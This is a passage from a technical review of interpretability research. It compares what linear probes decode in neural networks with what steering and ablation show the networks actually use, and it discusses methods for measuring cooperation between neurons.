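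Sutter, Yao and colleagues also tested a more plausible rule than the one about gender: that Llama-3.1-8B adds 27 and 64 as people do, by carrying a one from the units to the tens. If it does, swapping in the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 should change its answer from 91 to 81. They found a two-dimensional subspace in which such swaps were effective. But removing this subspace lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 99.12% on average. The model evidently doesn't need the subspace to add, although other components may have compensated for its removal.

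Sutter, Yao and colleagues also moved activations to many points in the two-dimensional space and recorded the output at each. For the carry and the gender rule, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the direction that changed the output. For ordinary agreement between subject and verb, the two directions could be aligned, and singular and plural inputs already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

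## Direct comparisons of decodable and causal directions

A linear probe can find a direction that separates the inputs but doesn't affect the output. We can check by changing the activations along that direction and seeing whether the output changes as predicted. Researchers who compared decodable and causal directions in the same network have sometimes found that they matched and sometimes that they had almost nothing in common. The result depends heavily on how the researchers fitted the probe and where in the network they applied it.

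### Editing a birth year

One of the most detailed comparisons builds on Heinzerling and Inui's *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024). They asked Llama 2 questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" and used partial least squares to predict the model's answer from its activations for the name. This regression method picks directions along which the activations covary strongly with the label. In the 13-billion-parameter model, seven directions in the 5,120-dimensional activation space predicted the stated birth year with an $R^2$ of 0.91.

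They then shifted the activations of 100 new names along one direction at a time, in 80 steps. For Popper, the model correctly answered 1902 before any shift. Moving one way along the fifth direction changed the answer to 1929, then 1957 and eventually 2012, and moving the other way changed it to 1880. The rank correlation between the size of the shift and the year the model gave was 0.98 for the fifth direction, compared with 0.91 for the first, which covaried most with the label, and only 0.39 for the sixth.

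Across all the test names, the rank correlation for birth year was 0.84. But properties that were easy to decode were not always easy to control. Elevation had by far the lowest $R^2$, at 0.43, yet shifts along its direction produced a rank correlation of 0.88. Population and longitude both had an $R^2$ of at least 0.79, but their rank correlations were only 0.65 and 0.55. A high rank correlation also doesn't mean the answers are sensible. For the town of Zittau, shifts along the population direction raised the answer from 40,000 to 7.5 billion.

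The edits also changed answers about other properties. Shifting birth year changed the stated year of death, with a rank correlation of 0.68, which is reasonable because people born later usually die later. But edits in the 13-billion-parameter model also shifted answers about unrelated properties, with an average correlation of 0.58, compared with 0.85 for the intended property. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the correlations were 0.53 for unrelated properties and 0.65 for the intended one. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model partly represents "large" and "small" in general and converts this into years or metres depending on the question.

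### The same probe with and without a penalty

Emneby and colleagues chose birth years because a direction that controls the answer was already known to exist, so they could attribute any failure to change the output to the probe. They gave Llama-2-7B 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19", so that the next token was the decade digit. They then computed an expected decade between 0 and 9 from the model's probabilities for the ten digits.

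To test a direction, they took two people, say one born in the 1920s and one born in the 1980s. They replaced the first person's coordinate along the direction with the second's, as distributed alignment search (DAS) does. If the model relies on this direction for birth year, the expected decade should move from about 2 to about 8. The intervention loss is the mean squared difference between the expected decade after the swap and the second person's true decade.

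Their other testbed was a small transformer for which they could calculate the exact correct output after any intervention. It predicts the next symbol generated by a random process with three hidden states. The best possible predictor must track the *belief state*, the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. Earlier researchers had shown that linear probes recover the belief state from this network almost perfectly, but had not intervened on the probes' directions. Emneby and colleagues shifted the activations by the amount that should move the probe's reading to a chosen belief state, then compared the network's predictions with those implied by that state.

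In each network they compared an unpenalised probe, a ridge probe and DAS. They chose the ridge penalty that gave the lowest intervention loss.

| Network | Method | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | No penalty | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.000000012 | 89.8° |
| Small transformer | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.00195 | 5.10 | 28.9° |
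| Small transformer | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.00188 | 9.72 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | No penalty | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge | 0.251 | 7.07 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.689 | 6.42 | 8.28 | 0° |

The unpenalised probe had the lowest probe loss in both networks, but intervening along it barely affected the output. In Llama, its intervention loss was the same as with no intervention. The ridge probe and DAS roughly halved the intervention loss in Llama and cut it by a factor of more than 100 in the small transformer.

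In Llama, the direction found by DAS had a probe loss of 0.689. Emneby and colleagues had scaled the birth years to a variance of 1, so the direction with the strongest causal effect accounts for only about 31% of the variation in birth year. A researcher looking for the direction that predicts birth year most accurately would not have chosen it.

An angle of 26.3° is a close match, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost always within a few degrees of perpendicular. The ridge probe came this close to the DAS direction even though interventions were used only to choose among about a dozen penalties. As the penalty grew, the probe direction in Llama turned towards the DAS direction, came closest at the penalty with the lowest intervention loss, and then turned away.

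The unpenalised probe had so little effect partly because the activations vary little along its direction. Their standard deviation was about 13 times smaller than along the ridge direction, so a swap between two people hardly changed the activation. A larger change along the probe's direction might have changed the output, but it would also have produced activations that no name in the data produces.

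The heavily weighted directions could matter in combination, even if each does nothing alone. To check this in Llama, Emneby and colleagues used DAS to search all combinations of the 100 principal directions with the largest weights in the unpenalised probe. They found no direction that noticeably affected the output. These 100 directions held only about 35% of the probe's squared weight, so the check is incomplete. In the small transformer, a search over seven directions that held more than 99.9% of the squared weight also found no such direction.

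High variance alone does not make a direction useful. Llama's top principal direction had about 6,700 times the variance of the best ridge direction, but the ridge probe gave it little weight.

### When held-out accuracy reveals the problem

All the losses in the table were measured on the probes' training data, so the unpenalised probes may have overfitted. In Llama this was largely true. When Emneby and colleagues held out a fifth of the prompts, the unpenalised probe's loss rose from 0.05 on the training prompts to 0.38 on the new ones, while the ridge probe's rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. An ordinary check on held-out data would have been enough to reject the unpenalised probe.

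For 3,976 of Llama's 4,096 principal directions, the covariance with birth year was within three standard errors of zero, small enough to be due to chance. A probe fitted without a penalty on its weights can still give large weights to the low-variance directions among them.

In the small transformer, by contrast, the unpenalised probe's loss on held-out sequences was 0.00043, less than a tenth of the ridge probe's 0.0049, yet steering with the unpenalised probe still did almost nothing. This network's full data set contains every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, weighted by its probability, so it has no sampling noise, and the covariance between a quiet direction and the belief state carried over to the held-out sequences.

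Emneby and colleagues do not establish the origin of this covariance. A single direction with a variance of about $10^{-18}$ held 91.5% of the unpenalised probe's squared weight. Rounding errors could matter at that scale, so the result from the small transformer may overstate how often a probe that predicts well on new data has no causal effect. It still clearly shows that good held-out accuracy does not guarantee a causal effect.

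They advise choosing the penalty by its effect in interventions. Gurnee and Tegmark had chosen theirs by cross-validation, which would probably have avoided the worst of the problem in Llama but not in the small transformer. Running interventions for every candidate penalty means that probing no longer takes little compute. The evidence covers only one language model and only regression probes, while most probes used in practice are classifiers.

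### Between the best classifier and the mean difference

For classifiers, the natural alternative to a fitted probe is the mean difference. Marks and Tegmark (2024) compared the two for true and false statements, and Sadeghi and Becker cite their work as evidence that the mean difference can steer better than a trained probe. But comparing two fixed directions doesn't show whether a direction between them would steer better still. A direction can also appear to steer better only because it disturbs the model more.

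Sadeghi and Becker therefore tested 13 points on the path from a discriminant that corrects for the spread within each class to the mean difference, as well as the mean difference itself. They used true and false answers to questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark and positive and negative Yelp reviews, in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. To make the comparison fair, they fixed the side effect of steering on 200 unrelated sentences from Wikipedia:

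$$K=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_T(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Here $N$ is the set of unrelated sentences, and $p_0$ and $p_T$ are the model's probabilities for the next token without and with steering. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero if they are identical. Sadeghi and Becker compared all directions, each at the strength that gave the same small $K$.

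The measure of decoding was the AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in the true answer's lead over the best false answer. For sentiment, it was the change in the odds of positive words after "Overall, the experience was". The table gives each steering effect as a multiple of the mean difference's effect. The penalty is in units of $\tau$, the average within-class variance per dimension.

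| Concept | Model | Best AUROC | Effect at $\lambda=\tau$ | Effect at $10\tau$ | Effect at $100\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.960 | 0.21 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.961 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.12 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.968 | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.981 | 0.76 | 1.21 | 1.29 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.966 | 0.79 | 1.42 | 1.51 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.978 | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.16 |

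Decoding was best at penalties near $\tau$ and fell to an AUROC of 0.60–0.89 at the mean difference. Steering worked best at penalties between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$, much closer to the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, which gave 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In 59 of them, the best steering directions were at least as far toward the mean difference as the best probing directions. This count is slightly lenient because it includes ties.

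The probe direction is a weak steering direction mainly because most of its length goes into cancelling other variation. The best probes have a cosine of only 0.25–0.46 with the mean difference, and the limit on side effects allows a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as large along the probe direction as along the mean difference. Steering curves predicted by assuming that the output responds only to the part of the push along the mean difference had a correlation of at least 0.91 with the measured curves in all six cases.

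For truthfulness, these results support Marks and Tegmark's preference for the mean difference, since no other direction on the path was better by the 10% that Sadeghi and Becker had required in advance. For sentiment, an intermediate direction beat the mean difference by 27–56% on new data, but when the probe and the steering used the same texts, this advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. With matched texts, however, an intermediate direction in Gemma was 1.87 times as effective as the mean difference for truthfulness. So the evidence that the best probe is a poor choice for steering is much stronger than the evidence for any particular replacement.

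The directions came from a formula rather than from training, and there were fewer examples than dimensions, so a standard logistic probe might behave somewhat differently. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined an existing truth probe for Gemma-2-9B using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The features that the probe weighted most overlapped by only about 12% with those that mattered most to the model.

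Ablating features from the overlap changed up to 27% of the model's outputs. Ablating the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and ablating random features changed 1%. The probe was therefore a useful guide to some of the features the model uses, but its weights alone were a poor guide. When Tiwari and colleagues also considered how active each feature was, ablating the features they selected changed outputs nearly three times as often as ablating those with the largest probe weights.

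### Counting objects in images

The locations in a network where information can be decoded can also differ from those where it affects the output. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a 12-layer vision transformer that counts black squares and rectangles with perfect accuracy. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. It also has a classification token, called CLS, from which it produces its answer.

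Huang and Chang's main example used one image with objects A and B and another with only object A. They copied the activation of object A from the two-object image into the one-object image. In the middle layers, this changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, and the reverse swap changed it from 2 to 1. Since object A was in the same place in both images, its token must have carried information about the rest of the image.

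Linear probes on these tokens decoded the exact count poorly in the middle layers. Their accuracy exceeded 90% only in the final layers, where swapping the tokens no longer changed the answer. For the CLS token, probe accuracy was above 90% in the middle layers, but swaps changed the answer only near the end of the network.

Some of this mismatch follows from the architecture. After the last attention module, object tokens can no longer affect CLS, so they cannot affect the answer, whatever they contain. If we swap CLS too early, later attention modules can write the original count back into it. The effect of a swap therefore depends on what the remaining layers do with the token, which a probe does not measure.

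The weak decoding in the middle layers may partly reflect a lack of data, since the probes had only 750 training images for activations with 768 entries and could fit almost any labels. The probes were also trained to predict the total count, which may be the wrong variable. Copying one object's token from an image with three objects into an image with only that object raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3. This suggests that each token contributes part of the evidence for the count. A probe for the total can miss such a contribution even if the network depends on it.

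In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues report a similar gap for Qwen3-VL-8B, which processes both text and images. They computed the difference between the model's average activations for text and for images, then removed this direction while the model answered text-only questions. Removing it at layer 8 lowered accuracy on questions about coloured objects by 75.7 percentage points but raised accuracy on logic puzzles about liars by 2 points. None of 100 random directions had a comparable effect.

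This direction nevertheless distinguished navigation questions from logical expressions with only 54.0% accuracy, compared with an average of 82.5% for single random directions and 100% for a probe on the whole activation. Random directions did so well because the two tasks use different words. These results do not directly compare decodability and causal use for one variable, because removing the direction hardly affected navigation in this model. In Chameleon-7B, by contrast, a direction of the same kind separated the two tasks perfectly at layer 5, and removing it there lowered navigation accuracy by 27.6 points.

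A third study of image models reports an even larger gap, but its test was poorly designed. *Encoded but Disconnected* (Zhang, 2026) examined three models that had answered yes-or-no questions about objects in pictures. It applied each model's own output layer to its intermediate activations, a technique called the logit lens. In 68–91% of the models' wrong answers, the correct answer ranked first at one or more of the middle layers. But copying activations from other examples corrected at most 2% of answers.

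This null result was nearly inevitable, so it can't show that the models don't use the intermediate answer. When the correct answer was "no" and the model said "yes", Zhang took the replacement activations from an example where the model had correctly answered "yes". Copying them would reinforce the "yes", but only a change to "no" counted as success.

### Probe directions that control the output

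In other cases, a direction that decodes a property also controls it. Zhang and colleagues cite a GPT model trained on records of Othello games as a precedent for internal states that are both decodable and causal. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) moved this model's activations along the linear probe directions for "mine" and "yours", in effect flipping a piece on the board. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board.

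This is strong evidence because the expected change is specific. Flipping one stone makes certain moves legal and others illegal, and general damage to the network would not produce that pattern. The labels also matter. Whether a move is legal depends on which stones belong to the player about to move, so "mine" and "yours" are closer to what the model has to compute than "black" and "white".

A model's output language is another such property. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) tested seven models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. At each layer, Srivastav computed the top 150 principal directions of the activations and chose the one along which two languages differed most relative to their spread. This is a simple kind of probe, and because it considers only the directions with the most variance, it avoids the low-variance directions that distorted the unpenalised probes.

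In Qwen 3.5-2B, a push towards Chinese at layer 18 made 99.4% of the output characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random push of the same size. A push in the opposite direction reduced the Chinese share to 0.1%, compared with 86.6% for a random push. These pushes were five times the average distance between the two languages, so they are better evidence that the direction can control the language than of how the model normally uses it. At layer 20, a push from Spanish to Chinese gave complete control at just the average distance.

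Moderate steering also left much of the model's ability intact. On 200 school science questions, it made the model reason in Chinese 98% of the time, and accuracy fell from 92.0% to 80.5%, mainly because some answers lacked the required format. With stronger steering, every answer was in Chinese, but none was valid. When both directions disturbed the model equally, Srivastav's direction switched the language about twice as often as the mean difference. This is further evidence that the mean difference is not always the best choice.

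Probes can also help locate information that a model uses. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) reports that overwriting Qwen3-VL-8B's activations at the locations where probes were most accurate greatly reduced its ability to answer questions about the colour and shape of parts of a diagram. The loss was larger than in a control condition. But overwriting a whole activation deletes more than the probed property, so the result supports the choice of location rather than the probe's direction.

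In the successful cases, the output depends directly on the property. A model cannot choose a legal Othello move without some information about the board, and it cannot choose a word without selecting a language. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) shows both a successful and an unsuccessful case in the same small networks, which learned to process nested brackets. To close a bracket correctly, a network needs information about the type of the most recent bracket still open. Blocking the attention link that supplies this information destroyed performance. The depth of nesting was also decodable, but ablating the probe's directions for depth had almost no effect. The two interventions were of different kinds, and the networks had only two layers, but the result is what we would expect if the task requires bracket type more than depth.

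Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, trained a probe on the first 48 tokens of a model's reasoning about logic puzzles. The probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758. Steering along directions from earlier probes of the same model did not improve the answers. Such a probe may detect signs that the reasoning is going badly, and changing those signs would not necessarily fix the reasoning.

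## Measuring how neurons work together

Steering or ablating a direction can show that a network uses it, but a direction usually combines many neurons, and the experiment treats them as a single unit. *Hedonic Neurons*, which argues that probing ignores cooperation, attempts to compare the effects of ablating neurons separately and together across whole layers of language models.

### Interaction between two neurons

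Let $f$ be a network's output on some input, $f_{-i}$ the output after ablating neuron $i$, and $f_{-ij}$ the output after ablating both $i$ and $j$. The *interaction* between the two neurons is

$$I_{ij} = f - f_{-i} - f_{-j} + f_{-ij}.$$

The table applies this to four outputs that depend on two neurons, each either on or off. Both neurons are on for the original input, and ablating a neuron switches it off. The last column gives each neuron's weight in a least-squares linear probe for the output, assuming all four combinations are equally common.

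| Output | Both off | One on | Both on | Interaction | Probe weight per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| AND (both needed) | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | ½ |
| OR (either enough) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | ½ |
| Product of ±1 states | 1 | −1 | 1 | +4 | 0 |

When the output is a sum, each neuron contributes the same amount whatever the other does, so the interaction is zero. A positive interaction, as for AND, is called *synergy*, and a negative one, as for OR, is called *redundancy*.

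In each case, swapping the two neurons doesn't change the output, so the best probe weights them equally. AND and OR produce the same probe direction and differ only in the probe's constant (−¼ for AND and +¼ for OR). With a cut-off of ½, both probes classify every case correctly. Nobody could tell from the direction or the accuracy whether the output needs both neurons or only one.

Probes do worse on the last row. If we write "off" as −1 and "on" as +1, the output is the product of the two states, so it is 1 when they match and −1 when they differ. If we know only one neuron's state, both outputs are still equally likely, and the probe gives both neurons a weight of zero. As with XOR, no linear classifier can get more than three of the four combinations right, although the two neurons together determine the output.

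We could give the probe the product of the two activations as a third input. If on is 1 and off is 0, the probe's weight on the product would be 0 for the sum, +1 for AND and −1 for OR, which are the interactions. But this works only because the label here is the network's own output and only these two neurons affect it.

The sign of the interaction is easy to get wrong. If $D_i = f - f_{-i}$ is the damage from ablating neuron $i$, and $D_{ij}$ the damage from ablating both, then

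$$I_{ij} = D_i + D_j - D_{ij}.$$

When the output is the AND of two neurons, ablating either one does all the damage, so the joint damage (1) is less than the sum of the separate damages (2). When the output is the OR, ablating only one does no damage, so the joint damage (1) is more than the sum (0). Joint damage that exceeds the sum therefore indicates redundancy.

The result also depends on how we measure the output. Suppose a word's log-odds are −4 with two neurons off, and each neuron adds 2 when on. In log-odds, the interaction is zero and the neurons appear independent. In probability, the output is 0.018 with both off, 0.119 with one on and 0.5 with both on, so the interaction is +0.28 and the neurons appear synergistic. If the log-odds start at 0 instead, the interaction in probability is −0.28 and the neurons appear redundant.

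Averaging over inputs can hide an interaction completely. If we ablate each neuron in the product example by setting it to its average value of 0, the interaction is +1 when the neurons' states match and −1 when they differ. These values average to zero over all inputs, the same result as for two neurons that do nothing.

### Stable coalitions

Chowdhury and colleagues looked for synergistic groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. They had fine-tuned each model to read a search query and a passage and return one number. Depending on the task, this number was the passage's relevance to the query, the share of the query's words that occur in the passage, or their average frequency adjusted for length. For the fine-tuning they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small additions to the existing weights, and applied it only to the MLPs of layers 7 to 14.

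They tried two scores for pairs of neurons. The first, orthogonal co-activation, is

$$\phi_{ij} = \big(1-|\cos(u_i,u_j)|\big)\,\rho(a_i,a_j),$$

where $u_i$ holds the weights through which neuron $i$ writes to the residual stream, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two neurons' activations. It is high for neurons that are active together but write in different directions. The second, pairwise ablation synergy, is the interaction $I_{ij}$ averaged over inputs. Here ablation means returning a neuron to its weights from before the fine-tuning, so the score concerns what fine-tuning added.

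A layer with about 14,000 neurons has roughly 100 million pairs, so Chowdhury and colleagues estimated the second score from derivatives of the output instead of ablating every pair.

The pair scores were turned into groups using a *hedonic game*, a model from economics in which players care only about who else is in their group. A neuron's "preference" for a group is its average pair score with its three highest-scoring partners in that group. A division of the neurons into groups is *stable* if no other set of neurons could form a group in which every member would score higher than in its current one.

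Nobody can check every possible group, so the algorithm works with a sample:

1. Draw 800,000 groups of 2 to 10 neurons at random and keep the 80,000 with the highest scores.
2. For each neuron, find the best sampled group that contains it, and draw arrows from the neuron to its three best partners in that group.
3. Find a set of neurons that can all reach one another by following arrows, with no arrow leading out of the set.
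4. Record this set as a coalition, remove its neurons and repeat with the rest.

The settings aim, with 90% confidence, for a division that at most 10% of randomly drawn groups would disrupt. This guarantee applies to the pair scores, but it doesn't show that those scores measure cooperation in the network.

### Coalitions against clusters

For comparison, Chowdhury and colleagues also formed groups at random and with two standard methods that cluster neurons with similar activations. The table gives the results for relevance. The ablation drop is the loss in NDCG@10, a measure of ranking quality on which the fine-tuned models scored about 0.75. The fourth column gives the squared correlation between a group's average activation and the standard search statistic that fits it best. For the last column, the researchers fitted a ridge regression to the groups' average activations and tested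 it on new queries.

| Groups | Average pair interaction | Ablation drop | Best match to a search statistic ($R^2$) | Ridge regression ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.02 to 0.03 | 0.01–0.02 | 0.06–0.07 | 0.12 |
| K-means clusters | −0.19 to −0.13 | 0.03–0.04 | 0.13–0.14 | 0.21 |
| Hierarchical clusters | −0.12 to −0.08 | 0.04 | 0.16–0.18 | 0.21 |
| Coalitions, co-activation | 0.04 to 0.05 | 0.09–0.10 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.38 |
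| Coalitions, ablation synergy | 0.11 to 0.14 | 0.14–0.17 | 0.63–0.67 | 0.47 |

The ablation drops are the best evidence here. Returning one coalition to its old weights did several times as much harm as returning one cluster. Coalitions ranged from pairs to a group of more than 150 neurons, and varied in size much more than clusters did. But resetting random groups with the same mix of sizes as the coalitions did little harm, so size alone does not explain the difference.

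But a large drop can occur without synergy. In the two-neuron examples, ablating both neurons removes the entire output for OR as well as AND. Ablating a coalition of neurons that all do the same job would also cause a large drop, as would ablating individually important neurons that don't interact.

The first column concerns interaction, but the result is partly circular because the method chose the last row's groups for their high values of the same quantity. The advantage of 0.29 given in the introduction and conclusion is over k-means clusters, which did worse than random groups. The advantage over random groups, averaged over the three models and three tasks, is about 0.13.

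The last two columns are correlations. A ridge regression on average activations is a linear probe with fewer inputs, so Chowdhury and colleagues rely in part on the kind of evidence they criticise. Their results suggest that coalitions make good inputs for a probe. But they did not compare coalitions with neurons that a probe had selected, and Gurnee's sparse probes would have been the obvious choice. Without that comparison, the experiments don't show that probing misses the coalitions.

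The co-activation score is no better than a probe at distinguishing kinds of cooperation. It depends only on the neurons' activations and output weights, so it does not reflect how later layers use the neurons' outputs. In both the AND and OR examples, the two neurons' activations are uncorrelated, so the score is zero.

The results for the two simpler tasks are hard to interpret for another reason. The share of query words in a passage lies between 0 and 1, so a model that always answered 0.5 would have a mean squared error of at most 0.25. An appendix lists the errors after fine-tuning as 0.05 for Pythia, 0.52 for Llama and 10.94 for Mistral. If these figures describe the models in the experiments, Llama and Mistral had not learned the task. Ablating a coalition raised Mistral's error by 0.13, or about 1%. The same kind of ablation nearly quadrupled Pythia's error, raising it by 0.14, which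 is a much more convincing result.

### What did the ablation score measure?

In the September 2025 preprint, Chowdhury and colleagues defined the ablation score with a minus sign in front of the interaction, but defined synergy without one in an appendix. With the minus sign, AND would score −1 and OR +1, so the algorithm would collect redundant neurons and label them cooperative. The version published at ICLR 2026 drops the minus sign, so the two formulas agree.

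The result tables are the same in both versions, so the minus sign was probably a misprint. Neurons with similar activations are likely to be redundant, and the clusters have negative scores, which supports this reading. But the published text still describes a positive score as meaning that joint ablation changes the output "more than additively", as happens with OR.

There is a deeper problem with the output that the score uses. To measure synergy where it arises, Chowdhury and colleagues applied the model's final output weights directly to the residual stream after the layer in question. As they write it, the result is

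$$f = w\cdot\Big(h+\sum_i a_i u_i\Big)+b = w\cdot h + b + \sum_i a_i\,(w\cdot u_i).$$

Here $h$ is the vector before the MLP adds its output, and $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$. Each neuron has its own term in the sum, and ablating one neuron leaves the other terms unchanged. The interaction between any two neurons in the same layer is therefore exactly zero.

The reported scores are not zero, so the computation must have differed from this formula. It may have included a normalisation step, which rescales the whole vector and so makes each neuron's effect depend slightly on all the others. That would be a rather uninteresting form of cooperation. Measuring $f$ at the model's real output would avoid the problem, because the later layers can then combine the neurons nonlinearly.

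The published version adds a test on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, with the 256 entries of its residual stream as the "neurons". Ablating a coalition lowered accuracy by 0.91 percentage points on average, compared with 0.33 for hierarchical clusters and 0.18 for random groups. Some coalitions seemed to have a clear visual meaning. One was most active on 0s and 8s, which share a round loop, and another on 3s and 7s, which share a bar at the top.

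Chowdhury and colleagues also ran the method on an untrained network. In the third hidden layer of the trained network, 88% of the images that most activated a coalition showed the same digit, on average, compared with 20% in the untrained network. The coalitions therefore depend on what the network learned. But the pair scores came from the same kind of direct readout as in the language models, so they have the same problem.

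The method has further limits that its inventors acknowledge. It puts each neuron in only one coalition, although neurons such as the three that jointly identify "social security" take part in many features. It also leaves out attention and scores only pairs of neurons. Suppose three neurons carry the same information and any one of them is enough. Ablating one or two changes nothing, so each pair has an interaction of $1-1-1+1=0$, yet ablating all three destroys the output. Scoring every triple in a layer of 14,000 neurons would mean scoring about 460 billion of them.

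The researchers also tried to follow coalitions from one layer to the next, using the size of the weights between layers. Between 47% and 78% of coalitions disappeared at each step and almost none merged, which they interpret as a sign that later MLPs mainly filter and refine features. They rightly call this analysis exploratory. The residual stream carries a coalition's output to every later layer, so the information can survive even if the next layer has no matching group.

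### Neuron Shapley

A different approach gives each neuron one score that takes its partners into account. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, adapted the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings fairly among its members. Let $V(S)$ be the network's performance when only the neurons in the set $S$ are active. If we switch the neurons on one at a time in a random order $\pi$, a neuron's Shapley value is the average improvement at the moment it joins:

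$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[V(S_\pi^i\cup\{i\})-V(S_\pi^i)\big],$$

where $S_\pi^i$ is the set of neurons that precede $i$ in the order.

With two neurons there are only two orders, so

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\big[V(1)-V(\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac12\big[V(1,2)-V(2)\big].$$

For AND, neuron 1 contributes 1 only if it comes second, so its Shapley value is ½. For OR, it contributes 1 only if it comes first, which also gives ½. Ablating neurons one at a time would give both neurons in the OR pair a score of zero. The Shapley value is therefore better at finding neurons that have a backup, but it cannot distinguish a backup from a necessary partner.

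In fact, the Shapley values for all four outputs in the first table equal the probe weights. Ghorbani and Zou illustrate their method with two neurons that help only when both are present or both absent and do harm when only one is present. This is the product example, and its Shapley values are zero. The formula does consider every combination, but the averaging cancels the interaction. (With more than two neurons, Shapley values and probe weights can differ.)

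Ghorbani and Zou applied the method to Inception-v3, an image network with 17,216 filters, which are the counterpart of neurons. They removed a filter by fixing its output at its average. Removing the 10 filters with the highest values lowered accuracy on photographs from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters had no effect. Lowering accuracy to chance took about twice as many removals when the filters were chosen by *neuron conductance*, a gradient-based measure of importance.

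The scores also helped improve a smaller network that classified faces as male or female. The network was right for only 54.7% of Black women. Removing the filters that most reduced accuracy on a balanced set of faces raised its accuracy for Black women to 81.9%, with little loss on the original test data.

These experiments show that the method finds important filters, but they don't show how those filters work together. An exact calculation would require testing every subset of the network. On the smaller network, ordinary sampling took around 100,000 samples per filter, while a version that concentrates on the likely top filters took fewer than 10,000 for most filters.

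To save time, Ghorbani and Zou also skip combinations in which so many filters are missing that the network has stopped working. This is sensible, but it highlights a weakness of the definition, since much of the average comes from heavily damaged networks, where a filter's contribution may be weak evidence of its role in the intact network.

### Tracing what builds a probe's score

Researchers use circuit tracing to find the path of a computation as well as the importance of its parts. The usual method replaces each MLP with a *transcoder*, a separate network trained to reproduce the MLP's output as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. If researchers hold the attention patterns fixed, they can then calculate how much each feature adds to the input of each later feature. The result is an *attribution graph*, with features as nodes and contributions as links. The graph normally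 ends at the word the model is about to produce.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, end the graph at a probe instead. The simplest version of the idea needs no transcoder. Because the residual stream is a sum, a probe's score is also a sum of contributions from the embedding and every earlier module:

$$w\cdot h_\ell = w\cdot h_0+\sum_{k\le \ell}\big(w\cdot \mathrm{Attn}_k+w\cdot \mathrm{MLP}_k\big),$$

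where each term stands for the module's output on the given input. The transcoder divides the MLP terms into features and traces what activated them. A researcher can then find out which parts of the model produced a high score for toxicity, for example, on a particular prompt.

For each prompt, Palit and colleagues built one graph that ended at the probe and one that ended at the next token. They then ablated the features that occurred in only one graph, or in both. The table gives the results for two concepts in Gemma-2-2B.

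| Ablated features | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's graph | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the next token's graph | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both graphs | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

For toxicity, more than half of the probe's score came from features whose removal never changed the next token. The probe was therefore decoding information that the model did not need for its immediate output. This result was likely because the researchers had chosen only features outside the next token's graph. The ablations confirm that the graphs identified the right features, but toxicity could still affect later words.

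The separation was weaker for truthfulness, and in Llama-3.2-1B, removing the features specific to the truthfulness probe left its score unchanged. Palit and colleagues could also predict a probe's accuracy at different layers of Gemma from the shape of its graph (a rank correlation of 0.91). Accurate probes tended to have graphs dominated by a few strong features.

An attribution graph reveals more about cooperation than a list of important neurons, because its links show which features feed into which, but it may not distinguish AND from OR. For example, two features might each add 1 to the input of a third. The third feature needs both if it becomes active when its input exceeds 1.5, but either is enough if the threshold is 0.5. On a prompt where both features are active, the graph has the same two links with the same weights either way. To distinguish the two cases, the researcher has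 to check the threshold or ablate the features separately and together.

Transcoders also take considerable computing power to train, and they only approximate the MLPs they replace. Transcoders may not be necessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that ordinary MLP neurons describe a model's computations about as sparsely as learned dictionary features, and they built a tracing method that works on the neurons directly. Tracing neurons directly would make it easier to compare a circuit with the neurons a sparse probe selects.

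### Heads that count characters together

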